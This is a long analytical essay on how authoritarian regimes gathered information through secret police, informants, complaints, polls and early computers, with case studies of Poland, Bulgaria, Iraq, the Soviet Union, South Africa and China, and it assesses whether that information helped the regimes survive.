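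Hager and Krakowski reply that the instrument was only one of several pieces of evidence for the backlash, and that the corrected analysis has too few observations to detect much. Both points are fair, but reverse causation could explain their other statistical comparisons, which is why they used priests as an instrument. Having more officers was associated with more strikes in Upper Silesia, but it remains uncertain whether the officers caused any of them. Krakowski (2022) had already told a general audience, in a Project Syndicate article, that being watched can drive people to protest.

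### How being watched might lead people to protest

The study's interviews and memoirs make a backlash plausible, even though the statistics no longer establish one. Hager and Krakowski interviewed 20 people and analysed 62 testimonies by dissidents. In the testimonies, anger was the emotion most distinctively linked to surveillance. The writer Leopold Tyrmand recalled agents who knew which of his eleven pairs of underpants he liked most. Two interviewees said anger had helped them overcome their fear.

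Surveillance also gave people a reason to defy the regime in public. When anyone might be an informant, a newcomer to an opposition group had to prove that he was not one, most convincingly by doing something an informant would be unlikely to do. In 1977 Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice without knowing that it sheltered an opposition group. The group's members suspected him of working for the police and asked him to take part in a public hunger strike. He did, and they let him into the group. This is close to the reverse of preference falsification, because people who kept their opinions private risked being taken for informants.

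Acting openly also made informants less useful. Students in Katowice put their names on notice boards, reasoning that this would make it hard to conspire against them. The secret police acknowledged in briefs that informants at the university had become less important and were filing far fewer reports.

These accounts come mostly from people who kept resisting, and surveillance may have silenced many others who left no testimony. Friends of one activist, Janusz Wiśniewski, remembered that he was paralysed by fear after his first encounters with the secret police and stopped working for the union. A collection of dissidents' memories would contain more people like Świtoń than like Wiśniewski even if Wiśniewski's reaction were more common.

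The fall in sabotage is harder to explain, because one would expect people who are afraid to march to resist in less visible ways, such as working slowly. Hager and Krakowski propose that protest organisers suppressed sabotage themselves to deny the regime a pretext for violence. Solidarity posted guards during strikes to prevent theft and damage, and its leaders checked that members turned up for Saturday work.

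The dates do not fit this explanation well, because the Saturday-work records end in 1979 and Solidarity was founded in 1980. Hager and Krakowski found that places that protested in 1970 also tended to protest in the 1980s, but the finding comes from 63 municipalities in one province and doesn't show that organisers were enforcing discipline in between. Striking workers in the 1980s also demanded free Saturdays. Fear seems at least as likely an explanation. Hager and Krakowski doubt it, partly because sabotage was also lower where officers had no orders to monitor it, but few workers could have known what an officer's orders were.

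### Whether Upper Silesia was typical

Upper Silesia resembled the rest of Poland in average wages, urbanisation and Solidarity membership (26.1 per cent of its people in 1981, against 26.5 per cent nationally), so generalising from it to other countries is riskier than generalising to the rest of Poland. Hager and Krakowski think surveillance provokes protest only if it is fairly visible, covers much of people's lives and continues for years. Polish surveillance was visible partly because officers were incompetent. They once set out to bug a professor's flat and entered a neighbour's by mistake. People who don't notice surveillance have less to be angry about, so the argument may not apply to a government that reads messages remotely.

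Hager and Krakowski also compared about 200 countries and found slightly more protest where the US State Department's human rights reports described surveillance. This result is significant only at the 90 per cent level. Choulis and colleagues compared dictatorships and linked secret police to less protest.

### Martial law and the negotiated exit

Like the comparison of East German counties, the study of Upper Silesia cannot show what kept the regime in power. Its protest data end three years before the regime fell.

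The regime survived its largest wave of protest by using force. On 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who led the party and the government, imposed martial law. Soldiers and police broke up strikes and interned thousands of activists, and parliament outlawed Solidarity the following October. Open organisation had protected the movement against informants but had also made its leaders easy to find. The secret police grew from about 0.9 agents per 1,000 people in 1980 to 1.9 in 1984.

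Solidarity survived underground, and martial law did not repair the economy. After new strikes in 1988, party leaders negotiated with the opposition and agreed to hold partly free elections in June 1989. Solidarity won nearly every seat it was allowed to contest. By September it led a coalition government, and the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev did not intervene.

According to Nalepa and Pop-Eleches, the authorities set up a polling centre after Solidarity's rise because secret police reports alone had left them unprepared for unrest. In the centre's surveys from 1985 to January 1989, support for the party and support for the opposition were, on average, almost evenly balanced. A leader who trusted those figures could reasonably have expected the party to do much better in the June election than it did. The polls were a poor guide to the result, perhaps because some Poles hid their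 views from a state pollster or changed their minds in the last months.

Thomson (2024) argues in *The Polish People's Republic* that too little surveillance allowed opposition to spread among workers and students. After Stalin's death in 1953, the party's leaders were too divided to agree on how to repress opponents or control the secret police, which shrank. This left it with too few agents and informants to contain the opposition, and its expansion after 1980 came too late.

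East Germany is a useful check on this argument because it had the dense network that Poland lacked. The Stasi's staff alone came to more than five per 1,000 people. East Germany had no movement comparable to Solidarity before 1989, probably partly because of this closer surveillance. But its leadership still lost control within months of Poland's, and had less time to negotiate the terms.

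## Bulgaria and Iraq: what the secret police knew about the population

Bulgaria's communist leaders also lost power in 1989–90, although they knew in detail how unpopular they had become. Saddam Hussein's Ba'th Party knew much less about large parts of Iraq's population, yet it survived defeat in Kuwait, uprisings in the south and north, and twelve years of sanctions before a foreign army removed it in 2003. *State security, information, and repression* (Dimitrov and Sassoon, 2014) can compare the two regimes because historians have access to the internal papers of both.

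The Bulgarian papers include about 2,000 files from the party's Information-Sociological Center, which tracked public opinion for the leadership. Scholars had assumed these files were lost until they turned up in a closet during repairs to the state archive in Sofia, according to Dimitrov's *What the Party Wanted to Know* (2014). The Iraqi papers at Stanford's Hoover Institution total more than ten million page images, according to Stanford News's *Ba'ath Party archives at the Hoover Institution reveal brutality* (2018).

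### What Bulgaria's party learned from complaints

Dimitrov distinguishes information that a regime extracts through surveillance from information that citizens volunteer. In a 2023 interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, he said that surveillance reports are open to preference falsification because people may suspect they are being watched.

Bulgarian opinion polls had the same weakness. Some showed 90 to 92 per cent agreement with official policy. According to CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), a former employee of the Information-Sociological Center told Dimitrov that staff had warned the leaders these figures could not be true, and that the leaders knew it.

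Dimitrov considers complaints free from preference falsification, because a citizen who writes to the party to ask for a flat or an unpaid pension has no reason to pretend that all is well. This may overstate their reliability, since applicants can exaggerate their needs, and very few letters touched on what the regime considered politics. The writers were also not a random sample of Bulgarians. But when officials tallied the complaints, they could see which goods were in short supply, which local offices were ignoring policy and where officials were corrupt.

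The party learned different things from complaints and informants. If forty workers at one factory wrote to complain about unpaid wages, the party would learn what was wrong there, but it would need an informant to find out whether anyone was planning a strike. The party could then pay the wages, and the police could deal with any organiser.

For some years the party did respond. In the late 1960s it extended maternity leave, built housing quickly and let people own country homes. Later it raised wages and pensions and tried to supply more cars.

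People complain only if they expect an answer. Suppose that writing to the party and chasing the reply takes a family two days, and that a repaired roof is worth ten days' effort to them. They will write only if they think the chance of success is above 20 per cent. In Democracy and Autocracy's *Economic Shocks and Authoritarian Stability* (2020), Dimitrov cites the Center's figure that by 1988 only 14.5 per cent of complaints were resolved favourably, a third of the rate in the early 1980s. The family would have written at the earlier rate of roughly 43 per cent, but not at the 1988 rate.

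The number of complaints halved between 1984 and 1988 and fell substantially again in 1989, while the economy was getting worse. One regional administrator remarked that either the authorities had solved everyone's problems or people no longer trusted them. The second explanation was much more likely, because complaints rarely succeeded. An official who saw only the totals might have thought that people were happier.

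Dimitrov argues that complaints and protests are substitutes, so people who give up on writing letters may eventually protest. In East Germany too, people withdrew from the petition system in the late 1980s, and the only petitions that increased much were requests to move to West Germany or visit it. The timing fits the argument, but both countries were also in economic decline, and we cannot tell from national totals whether the people who stopped writing were the ones who later marched.

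### From prison terms to reprimands

Until the 1960s the Bulgarian secret police used rewards and punishments to recruit informants. They used the informants' reports to choose whom to watch, intimidate, torture or imprison for long terms. From the 1970s their methods became milder, according to the Wilson Center's *Ensuring Compliance*, a summary of a joint talk by Dimitrov and Sassoon. Most new informants were volunteers who wanted favours, and opponents received warnings and reprimands instead of prison sentences. Todor Zhivkov, who led the country for 35 years, even asked that people who told jokes against the regime not be prosecuted.

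In the talk, Dimitrov attributed this change to Western pressure over human rights, which the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 had strengthened. He argued that weaker repression contributed to the regime's collapse. Harsher punishment may not have saved it, however, since Ceaușescu's government in Romania relied much more on fear and fell even after sending in tanks.

### A well-informed party gives up power

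In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), Dimitrov argues that dictators can escape Wintrobe's dilemma because single-party communist regimes learned to measure discontent and outlasted every other type of dictatorship. These regimes also had disciplined parties and, in Eastern Europe, Soviet backing, so their longevity is weak evidence that information helps regimes last.

In Dimitrov's theory, a ruler can use information about discontent to spend money on the grievances that matter most or to punish selected opponents. The spending requires economic growth. Selective punishment requires a moderate level of fear, because once hardly anyone is afraid, there are too many open opponents to arrest selectively. Information lengthens a regime's life if both conditions hold, but even excellent information cannot save a regime if neither does.

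Bulgaria lost both in the 1980s. It did 80 per cent of its trade with the Soviet-led economic bloc, and it re-exported some of its Soviet oil to earn foreign currency. When the oil shipments declined, foreign debt rose quickly to $10 billion, about a fifth of national income. In July 1989 the central bank warned the Politburo in a top-secret letter that the country could neither borrow more nor pay what it owed the West. It repeated the warning in October.

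Zhivkov's more moderate colleagues had begun planning his removal that summer, after Chinese troops crushed the Tiananmen protests. Dimitrov says they judged that they could not hold power by force because the population was no longer frightened enough. On 10 November, the day after the Berlin Wall opened, they replaced Zhivkov with Petar Mladenov. During a large demonstration in December, Mladenov told his defence minister that it would be better if the tanks came. The tanks did not come, and Dimitrov suspects that the crews might have disobeyed or that tanks would have brought out more protesters, but he admits that firm evidence is lacking.

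Bulgaria's Communist Party negotiated with the opposition, gave up its monopoly on power and held competitive elections in June 1990, which it won under a new name. Good information had not kept the regime in place, though it may have helped insiders to leave it on favourable terms. They had legalised private firms and banks in 1989, and some later used their party and secret police connections to make money. Dimitrov stresses that they would have preferred to stay in power as well as be rich.

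Cuba also lost its Soviet trade, and its regime survived. Dimitrov credits anti-American nationalism, the emigration of discontented people, and the welfare benefits the government managed to keep. These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory about information harder to test, because one can always say afterward that a well-informed regime survived by using its information or fell because it was unable to use it. A proper test would have to measure growth and fear beforehand and predict which regimes would fall.

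### Whom the Ba'th Party knew

The Ba'th Party took power in a coup in July 1968, and Saddam Hussein took full control in 1979. Joseph Sassoon, who wrote a history of the party from its files, told Stanford News that officials had "massive information" on individuals from high school age to retirement and had cross-referenced it for more than thirty years. They collected details on every aspect of the lives of applicants to military colleges and police academies. They also asked high school students in surveys whether they considered themselves Ba'thists and graded clerics by loyalty, according to Musings on Iraq's *Review Lisa Blaydes, State Of Repression, Iraq Under Saddam Hussein* (2025).

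Some of this material was of doubtful use. The political scientist Lisa Blaydes found more than 2,000 rumours in the files, including one that tomatoes would become more expensive and another that Bill Clinton's mother was born in Mosul. Many of the rumours undermined the regime or encouraged people to act together, but the police could not necessarily tell from them whom to arrest. Officials also did not always carry out their orders. In the mid-1990s Saddam ordered that deserters have an ear cut off, but according to a later memo, doctors were performing too few of these amputations.

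Blaydes (2018) argues in *State of Repression* that the Iraqi regime often lacked important information about its population, and that the gaps were much larger for some communities than for others. "Culturally distant" groups, which lived far from the regime's core supporters or spoke another language, took more resources to monitor. The three northernmost Kurdish provinces were especially hard to monitor because of their mountains and many tribal leaders. Shi'a clerical networks were hard to monitor because they were built on families and their followers and included foreign students and supporters.

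Saddam's government knew Sunni Arabs best, because it relied on Sunni tribes from around his home town of Tikrit. In the 1990s, when sanctions forced it to shrink the army, some tribes from Ninewa and Anbar provinces felt cut off from the government's favours, and some of their members attempted assassinations and coups, all of which failed. The regime largely knew who was responsible, so it punished the rebellious officers and their families, including relatives who had done nothing, but left the wider community alone.

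Saddam's regime treated the Kurds very differently. At the end of the Iran–Iraq War, Saddam launched the Anfal campaign to destroy the Kurdish rebels. His forces deported whole communities, carried out mass executions and used chemical weapons. In 1999 the regime assassinated a leading Shi'a cleric, Mohammed Sadiq al-Sadr, and when his followers rioted, it punished them as a group.

Blaydes argues that collective punishment strengthened opposition by giving people a shared fate. A Kurdish villager who had avoided politics, or whose tribe disliked the rebels, could still lose his home, which gave him something in common with Kurds from rival tribes. In this account, the Anfal campaign turned a divided population towards Kurdish nationalism, and the punishments after 1999 strengthened support for Sadr's family. Sadr's son Moqtada led a mass movement after 2003.

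But nationalism did not unite the Kurds politically. Their two main parties fought a civil war from 1994, and in 1996 one of them invited Saddam's army in to help it against the other. Better information also might not have spared Kurdish civilians. Kurdish rebels were fighting the government while it was at war with Iran, and Saddam might have attacked the villages that sheltered them even with a complete list of the rebels' names.

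Blaydes does not argue that the regime simply favoured Sunnis and persecuted everyone else, and Sassoon's findings do not support that view either. According to a 2013 MERIP review of Sassoon's book, the standard form for party members asked whether an applicant was Muslim but not whether he was Sunni or Shi'a. Many citizens who avoided politics lived fairly ordinary lives.

### The price of guarding against coups

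A dictator's security forces can overthrow him, and the precautions he takes against them may leave him with less information about the rest of the population. Greitens calls this the coercive dilemma in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016).

A ruler who mainly fears a coup splits the security forces into rival agencies, so that no single chief can seize power, and recruits from a narrow group that he trusts. Rival agencies don't share what they know, and officers from a narrow group have few contacts in the rest of society. These officers struggle to identify individual opponents and have career reasons to compete in brutality. A ruler who mainly fears a popular uprising does better with one coordinated service that recruits widely, as East Germany's did. Such a service can find the organisers early and use less violence, but its chief is more dangerous to the ruler.

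Greitens classifies Iraq's security apparatus as fragmented. Iraq had several intelligence and security agencies, a Republican Guard, a Special Republican Guard and two other armed forces, but no central body to coordinate them. It had one internal security employee for every 5,090 people, compared with one for every 166 in East Germany. That count leaves out the ordinary Ba'th Party members who watched their colleagues. The ratio is also a poor guide to durability, since the Soviet Union had one employee for every 5,830 people and lasted about seven decades.

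Changes in other countries fit the theory. Taiwan coordinated its security services after 1955. Greitens told the Weatherhead East Asian Institute that violence in Taiwan fell over the 1950s, but that it rose steadily in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, who kept his agencies divided.

*Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) debates Greitens's theory. Risa Brooks objects that rulers have other defences against coups. Some communist governments in Eastern Europe, for example, kept centralised services and prevented coups through close party supervision and a professional army. If a ruler firmly controls a unified service, that control may be why he has little fear of a coup, and Greitens would then have cause and effect the wrong way round. Joseph Wright notes that almost all the cases Greitens studied became democracies peacefully, which most dictatorships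 do not.

Fragmentation alone cannot explain what the Iraqi regime knew, because the same rival agencies watched Sunni officers and Kurdish villagers but understood the officers much better. Narrow recruitment explains this more easily, since men from Tikrit had relatives and friends in the officer corps but few in the Kurdish mountains. Bulgaria also knew too little about its ethnic and religious minorities, because it recruited too few informants among them and they sent in few complaints. Dimitrov thinks this is why the party repressed and forcibly assimilated them. Cultural distance seems to have mattered in both countries, however their security services were organized.

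### Whether the less informed regime fell sooner

In March 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, rebels in the mainly Shi'a south and the Kurdish north seized most of the country's provinces. The regime had failed to prevent the largest revolt it ever faced. But the coalition gave the rebels no military help, and the Republican Guard stayed loyal and crushed them within weeks, killing tens of thousands of people. Saddam kept Baghdad but lost territory in the far north, where Kurdish parties later set up their own government under the protection of Western forces.

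Bulgaria's Communist regime was better informed than Iraq's Ba'th regime and lasted longer, about 45 years compared with 35. This comparison is unfair to Iraq, because an American-led invasion ended its regime, which no domestic opponent had managed to do. Sassoon also points out that Iraq had no superpower to help it against domestic opponents, which is one reason its repression never eased as Bulgaria's did. Iraq's regime coped better than Bulgaria's with a severe crisis at home.

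Control over finance may explain part of the difference. In *Economic Shocks and Authoritarian Stability*, the political scientist Victor Shih groups Iraq after 1991 with regimes that had strong parties and firm control over finance, and the Eastern bloc with those that had strong parties but weak control over finance. A government that depends on foreign lenders can go bankrupt when they stop lending, as Bulgaria's leaders knew in 1989. Saddam could cut off some groups and keep paying the people who protected him.

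Saddam Hussein knew most about the people best placed to overthrow him. His agencies missed a great deal in Kurdish villages but uncovered plots among Sunni officers. Bulgaria's Communist Party had excellent information about the public, but Zhivkov lost power to his own colleagues. This suggests that information about potential rivals matters most, but there are only two cases, and luck or loyalty could also explain the outcomes.

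Saddam was much worse at judging foreign governments. Blaydes notes that he expected his 1980 invasion of Iran to lead to a war of weeks, but it lasted eight years. He later misjudged how other countries would respond to his seizure of Kuwait, and more informants inside Iraq would not have corrected that mistake.

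## The Soviet Union and South Africa: early computers in authoritarian government

Bulgaria's leaders could measure discontent, but their failing economy left them without the money to relieve it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) offers a general explanation for such economic failures in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*. He argues that democracies usually outperformed dictatorships in the late twentieth century because they were far better at processing information. They spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships tried to handle both at the centre. Harari adds that AI could reverse this advantage, since machine learning works better with more data.

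The claim is mainly about innovation and economic growth, and a regime can do badly at both and survive. Harrison points out in *Secret Leviathan* that the Soviet state, which lasted 74 years, was one of the longest-lived modern dictatorships. It is still the best test of Harari's argument, because its leaders tried to run an entire economy from the centre and considered building a computer network to do it.

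### What the planners had to compute

A planner who wants to give builders 95 tonnes of steel has to order more than that. Steelworks need coal, and coal mines need steel. Suppose each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. Then

steel = 95 + 0.1 × coal

coal = 0.5 × steel

and the answer is 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. A real economy has many thousands of products. With the standard method of solving such equations, ten times as many products take about a thousand times as much arithmetic. Planners could group products together to save work, but then the plan no longer told a factory which kind of steel to make.

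By 1960 three million officials were trying to keep track of the Soviet economy, according to the New East Digital Archive. According to one forecast, meeting the growth targets would take a bureaucracy as large as the whole working population within 20 years. The bureaucracy never grew that large, partly because managers and workers got around the plan through personal favours.

### Why the ministries blocked a national network

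Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a specialist in military computing, proposed a network of computer centres that would process economic data in peacetime and military data in war. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the armed forces did not want to share their facilities with civilians.

Viktor Glushkov, who became director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev in 1962, pursued a larger version, the All-State Automated System (OGAS), which would have linked computers across the country. The state would still have set the plan, but computer models would have predicted shortages and surpluses. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, Glushkov may also have wanted electronic money.

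American officials took such plans seriously. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, could bring "a tremendous advantage". He thought self-teaching computers might be managing whole industries by 1970. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 computers and the United States 62,500, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017).

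Glushkov put his plan to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. The finance minister objected that computers could already switch the lights on and off in hen houses, and that nobody needed a national network of them. BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) reports a rumour that the minister was really worried about losing power to the Central Statistical Agency. The Politburo refused the money. A party congress the next year backed only local systems, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*.

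Each ministry then built its own computer system, incompatible with the others. The historian Slava Gerovitch writes in Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) that ministries behaved like fiefdoms and used computers to protect their power. The number of documents circulating in the economy rose from roughly 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. These totals can only be rough, but even a tenth of that increase would have been more than the people responsible for reading the documents could handle. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to make an ordinary flat iron.

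This history complicates Harari's account, in which dictatorships concentrated information in one place, because the Soviet leadership never managed to do so. The historian Benjamin Peters, who wrote a book on OGAS, does not think the project was bound to fail. In ASEEES's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, the interviewer sums up his argument as a reversal of the usual stereotypes, in which unrestrained competition among socialists wrecked the Soviet network, while central guidance and cooperation helped capitalists build the American ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet.

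### False reports and secret numbers

OGAS would also have depended on what factories reported. In the steel example, suppose the mine's manager wants spare steel and reports needing a fifth of a tonne for each tonne of coal when the mine needs only a tenth. A computer would solve the new equations correctly, but it would raise steel production to about 106 tonnes and send the mine twice as much steel as it needs.

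A document in the Reagan Library describes how this worked with labour. Plant managers and factory union committees staged reviews of work norms that left workers' wages intact. The ministries went along because they needed to keep workers to meet their output targets. The Central Statistical Administration then used the sham reviews in its figures on labour productivity. Treml explains in *Western Analysis and the Soviet Policymaking Process* that Soviet economists could not correct for such distortions in public, since they had to use officially approved statistics, however bad. A machine-learning system trained on these figures would have learned their errors.

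The mathematics of the dictator's dilemma in Putkaradze's model shows why speed would not have helped. The central equation is

d*v* = α(−*v* + *e*) d*t* + σ d*W*.

Here *v* is the gap between actual output and the plan, *e* is the part of the gap that advisers conceal, α is how strongly the ruler corrects what he sees, and the last term stands for random shocks such as bad weather. The ruler sees only *v* − *e*. If the harvest is 20 below plan (*v* = −20) and advisers hide 15 of that (*e* = −15), he sees a shortfall of 5 and corrects for 5. Without further shocks, the correction stops when *v* equals *e*. Output is then still 15 short, but the ruler believes the country has met the plan. A larger α, which can represent a faster planning computer, only brings output to that wrong level sooner. In the full model, advisers conceal more and more, so output keeps falling.

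Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. This is a poor test because the state forced peasants onto collective farms and millions starved in those years, so many explanations would fit the thirteen harvests.

Officials also withheld true figures from each other. In August 1948 the Finance Ministry, which was budgeting for the upkeep of prisoners and guards in the labour camps, asked the Interior Ministry to confirm how many there were. The Interior Ministry refused, because too many finance staff would learn the numbers. Harrison concludes that by the Soviet Union's last years even its top leaders did not know how much the country spent on defence. A network connecting the ministries would not have solved this unless the leaders had also changed the rules on who could know what.

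Harrison describes a trade-off between secrecy and state capacity, the state's ability to get things done. Secrecy made the regime safer, but past a certain point it weakened the government. For example, the authorities held back direct long-distance dialling, which kept the number of calls low enough for the KGB, the security service, to listen to. The average Soviet citizen made fewer than two long-distance calls in 1970, compared with 35 in the United States. The restriction helped the police but must have slowed down everyone with business in another city. Even the KGB could not always get the equipment it wanted. In 1974 its Lithuanian branch asked Moscow for a Xerox photocopier for its information and analysis division, and Moscow refused because it was short of foreign currency.

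The KGB also vetted candidates for positions of responsibility. Harrison and Zaksauskiene suggest in *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* that this vetting may have selected against talent, which would be another way policing harmed the economy.

### A warning from the KGB

The police had an easier information problem than the planners. They needed to know about a few thousand people at a time, and they could check one informant's story against another's.

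In 1978 an informant told the KGB that Algirdas Aulas, a 34-year-old section head at an electronics design bureau in Vilnius, was telling anti-Soviet jokes and praising American life. The KGB assigned other informants, who confirmed this. Officers then collected formal statements from his colleagues so that he could not work out who had informed on him. When three officers interviewed Aulas, he denied everything until they showed him what they knew, then said he had only wanted to entertain people and promised to change. The interviewers saw no need to keep watching him, but their superior ordered a year of surveillance. Harrison (2010), in *You Have Been Warned*, takes the case from the KGB's Lithuanian files and says that many others followed the same pattern.

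The KGB called this preventive work *profilaktika*. Between 1967 and 1974 it gave warnings to about 121,000 people across the Soviet Union, and only 150 of them, about one in 800, were later tried for state crimes (Nazrullaeva and Harrison 2024, *If You Do Not Change Your Behavior*). The KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, reported these numbers to the party leadership as proof of success, so he had reason to make them look good. Harrison notes that even if the true number of trials were fifty times higher, the rate of repeat offending would still be far lower than in Western prison systems.

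But most of the people the KGB warned were very different from released prisoners. Officers imprisoned or exiled committed dissidents rather than warning them. In some years, the largest group warned in Lithuania was young women who met foreign sailors at the port of Klaipėda. Many of those warned would probably never have committed a state crime even without a warning.

Andropov also pointed to a fall in prosecutions for state crimes, from 5,413 in 1959–62 to 2,423 in 1971–74. The courts may have caused some of that fall, since the Supreme Court had found in 1958 that too many cases lacked evidence of hostile intent. Prosecutions also hardly changed between 1967–70 and 1971–74, when the number of warnings rose by about 8 per cent.

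Warnings could frighten people, and perhaps their friends, into silence, but they did not prevent sudden protest. In May 1972 a student, Romas Kalanta, burned himself to death in the Lithuanian city of Kaunas. The KGB's attempt to head off demonstrations at his funeral made people angrier, and two days of disorder followed. Officers then put several hundred participants through *profilaktika*, and Lithuania became quiet again for sixteen years.

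### Which problem mattered in 1985–1991

The KGB gave 15,000 to 16,000 warnings a year until 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. By 1989 it was giving a few hundred. It still had informants, but the leadership had relaxed both repression and censorship. When mass opposition appeared in Lithuania in 1988, many members of the Communist Party and its youth league joined it.

The economic information problem probably did more damage, because it helped convince Gorbachev that the system needed reform. However, Soviet planners had worked with false and missing figures since Stalin's time, so bad information cannot explain why the state fell in 1991 rather than in 1961. Oil prices also fell sharply in 1986, which better statistics would not have prevented. Gorbachev's reforms then let people criticise the party, vote against its candidates and demand independence for their republics.

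In August 1991 the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who had the country's best files on the regime's opponents, joined a coup to stop the Soviet Union from breaking up. The coup collapsed within three days, after crowds gathered around the Russian parliament and the security forces did not attack it. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved. Harari's explanation is therefore more convincing for the Soviet economy's poor performance than for the end of the regime, where decisions about reform and force mattered more.

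### South Africa's registers and pass books

South Africa's white-minority government used its records mainly to control where black people could live and work. The National Party, which came to power in 1948, built the system of racial separation known as apartheid. Under the Population Registration Act of 1950, officials assigned every resident to a race and entered them in a national register. A 1952 law required African men aged 16 and over to carry a reference book with a photograph, identity number, employment record and permission to be in a town. The government later extended this requirement to African women. Anyone who could not show the book to a police officer could go to jail.

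Clerks also took the fingerprints of everyone who received a book and sent them to a central bureau in Pretoria. In *Biometric State* (2014), the historian Keith Breckenridge describes this as an attempt to gain total knowledge of the African population, but the work overwhelmed the bureau.

A paper fingerprint register is hard to search. Under the usual system, clerks first sort each set of prints by which of the ten fingers have a whorl, a circular pattern. This gives 1,024 groups, so five million sets spread evenly would leave nearly 4,900 in each. In practice some groups are far larger than others, and clerks have to subdivide them and then compare prints by eye. They could quickly find a man's card if he gave his real number, but identifying him could take much longer if he gave a false one.

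From the 1960s, the South African government moved many of its written records onto foreign computers. The British company ICL supplied machines for the records on Africans, and the American company IBM supplied machines for the register of white, Coloured (the official term for people of mixed ancestry) and Indian residents. That register covered about seven million people by the early 1980s. The computers made it faster to look up a number or a name, but clerks still did most fingerprint comparison by hand.

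The register also had gaps that computers could not fill. Breckenridge argues that officials neglected to register African births and deaths because they relied on fingerprints. The government often did not know the ages of the millions of adults it had fingerprinted, or who their children were.

### Why the pass laws failed

The police did not need a good register to arrest people under the pass laws. They could stop a man in the street, ask for his pass book and take him away if he did not have it. In a 1986 article, Michael Savage counted more than 17 million arrests and prosecutions under these laws between 1916 and 1984, an average of nearly 250,000 a year.

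Those arrests did not stop people from moving to the cities, because rural areas offered so little work. Suppose a man can earn 100 rand a month in Johannesburg and 10 at home. Even if he spends half of every year in jail for breaking the pass laws, he earns 600 rand in the city against 120 at home. A faster computer could raise his chance of arrest, but he would have to spend more than ten months a year in jail before staying at home paid better. Many employers were also glad to hire men like him.

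The pass laws also caused protest. On 21 March 1960, people in Sharpeville left their passbooks at home and offered themselves for arrest, and police shot dead at least 69 of them. The government briefly suspended pass arrests, banned the main African opposition movements, and then resumed the arrests.

In 1986 President P. W. Botha's government repealed the pass laws. By then millions of black people lived in the cities, legally or not, and businesses wanted a settled workforce. Enforcement was expensive, and a revolt had been spreading through the black townships since 1984. Botha continued to use repression. He declared a nationwide state of emergency that June, and the police detained thousands of people without trial. He also kept the population register, and a new law put all races on a common identity document.

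The regime lasted eight years after it repealed the pass laws. Strikes and township protests continued under the emergency. Foreign banks had refused to renew loans in 1985, and sanctions made it harder to borrow or trade. The end of the Cold War weakened the government's claim that it was defending the country against Soviet communism. In February 1990 Botha's successor, F. W. de Klerk, legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the largest opposition movement, and released its best-known leader, Nelson Mandela. Parliament repealed the Population Registration Act in 1991, while the government and the ANC were negotiating a new constitution. In April 1994 South Africans of all races voted together for the first time, and the ANC, whose members the security police had spent decades tracking, won 63 per cent of the vote.

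## China: informants, police databases and the choice of whom to repress

In the spring of 1989, a few months before the East European regimes fell, huge crowds gathered in Tiananmen Square in Beijing. China's Communist Party sent in the army and stayed in power. The government said roughly 200 people died, but outside estimates are much higher (WBUR 2024). In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei describes the surveillance system the party built afterwards. In his account, its leaders decided that preventive repression had failed and that they could not risk another Tiananmen.

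China's leaders began by hiring more police. Pei told the Democracy Paradox podcast that the police grew from fewer than 800,000 in 1989 to more than 2 million twenty years later. Domestic security spending rose twenty-fourfold between 1991 and 2020, according to WBUR, though the economy also grew many times over. Most of the technology came later. The police started building a national data network in the late 1990s and a large system of street cameras around 2005, and added facial recognition around 2015.

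### A small secret police inside a large party

China's domestic secret police is small for the country's population. In *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, Pei (2024) estimates that it has 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. The estimate assumes, from a few local disclosures, that 3 to 5 per cent of the police do this work. China would need about 8.5 million officers to have as many per head as the Stasi did.

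The party manages with so few because it divides the work among many organisations, which Pei calls "distributed surveillance". Ordinary police stations watch routine targets under the secret police's guidance. Universities, state-owned companies and neighbourhood committees watch their own students, workers and residents, and the party has cells (small branches) in all of them. At every level of government, a party body called a political-legal committee coordinates the surveillance. Pei says no Soviet-bloc regime had anything similar.

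The Chinese Communist Party may have partly escaped Greitens's coercive dilemma, in which a ruler who splits the security services to prevent a coup learns less about the population. The party splits them too, but its committees make them cooperate. It also limits the heads of the police and the Ministry of State Security to one term, whereas Mielke ran the Stasi for three decades. After Xi Jinping became leader in 2012, he removed the official in charge of the whole security system from the party's top decision-making group.

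The party also watches its own officials. Pei told Democracy Paradox that senior officials are not allowed to switch off their phones. One deputy governor switched his off while having an affair, missed a riot he was responsible for handling, and went to jail.

### What 15 million informants report

Pei estimated the number of informants from local yearbooks. Most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level governments publish an annual volume of their achievements, in which officials sometimes disclose how many informants they have. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimated that the largest category, the *xinxiyuan* (information personnel), makes up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. The upper figure is about the same share of the population as the Stasi's informants made up in East Germany.

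The comparison makes the Chinese network look stronger than it is, because the Stasi's informants worked for the secret police, while *xinxiyuan* seem to answer mainly to local party organisations and mostly work unpaid. Counties that publish such figures may also be unusual, and their officials have reason to exaggerate. Polish police chiefs inflated their informant lists to win promotion, and something similar probably happens in China. Pei told Behuniak (2024), in *Professor Minxin Pei on his book “The Sentinel State”*, that according to some local reports about 60 per cent of informants hand in nothing. Officials pass on only about a quarter of what the others provide.

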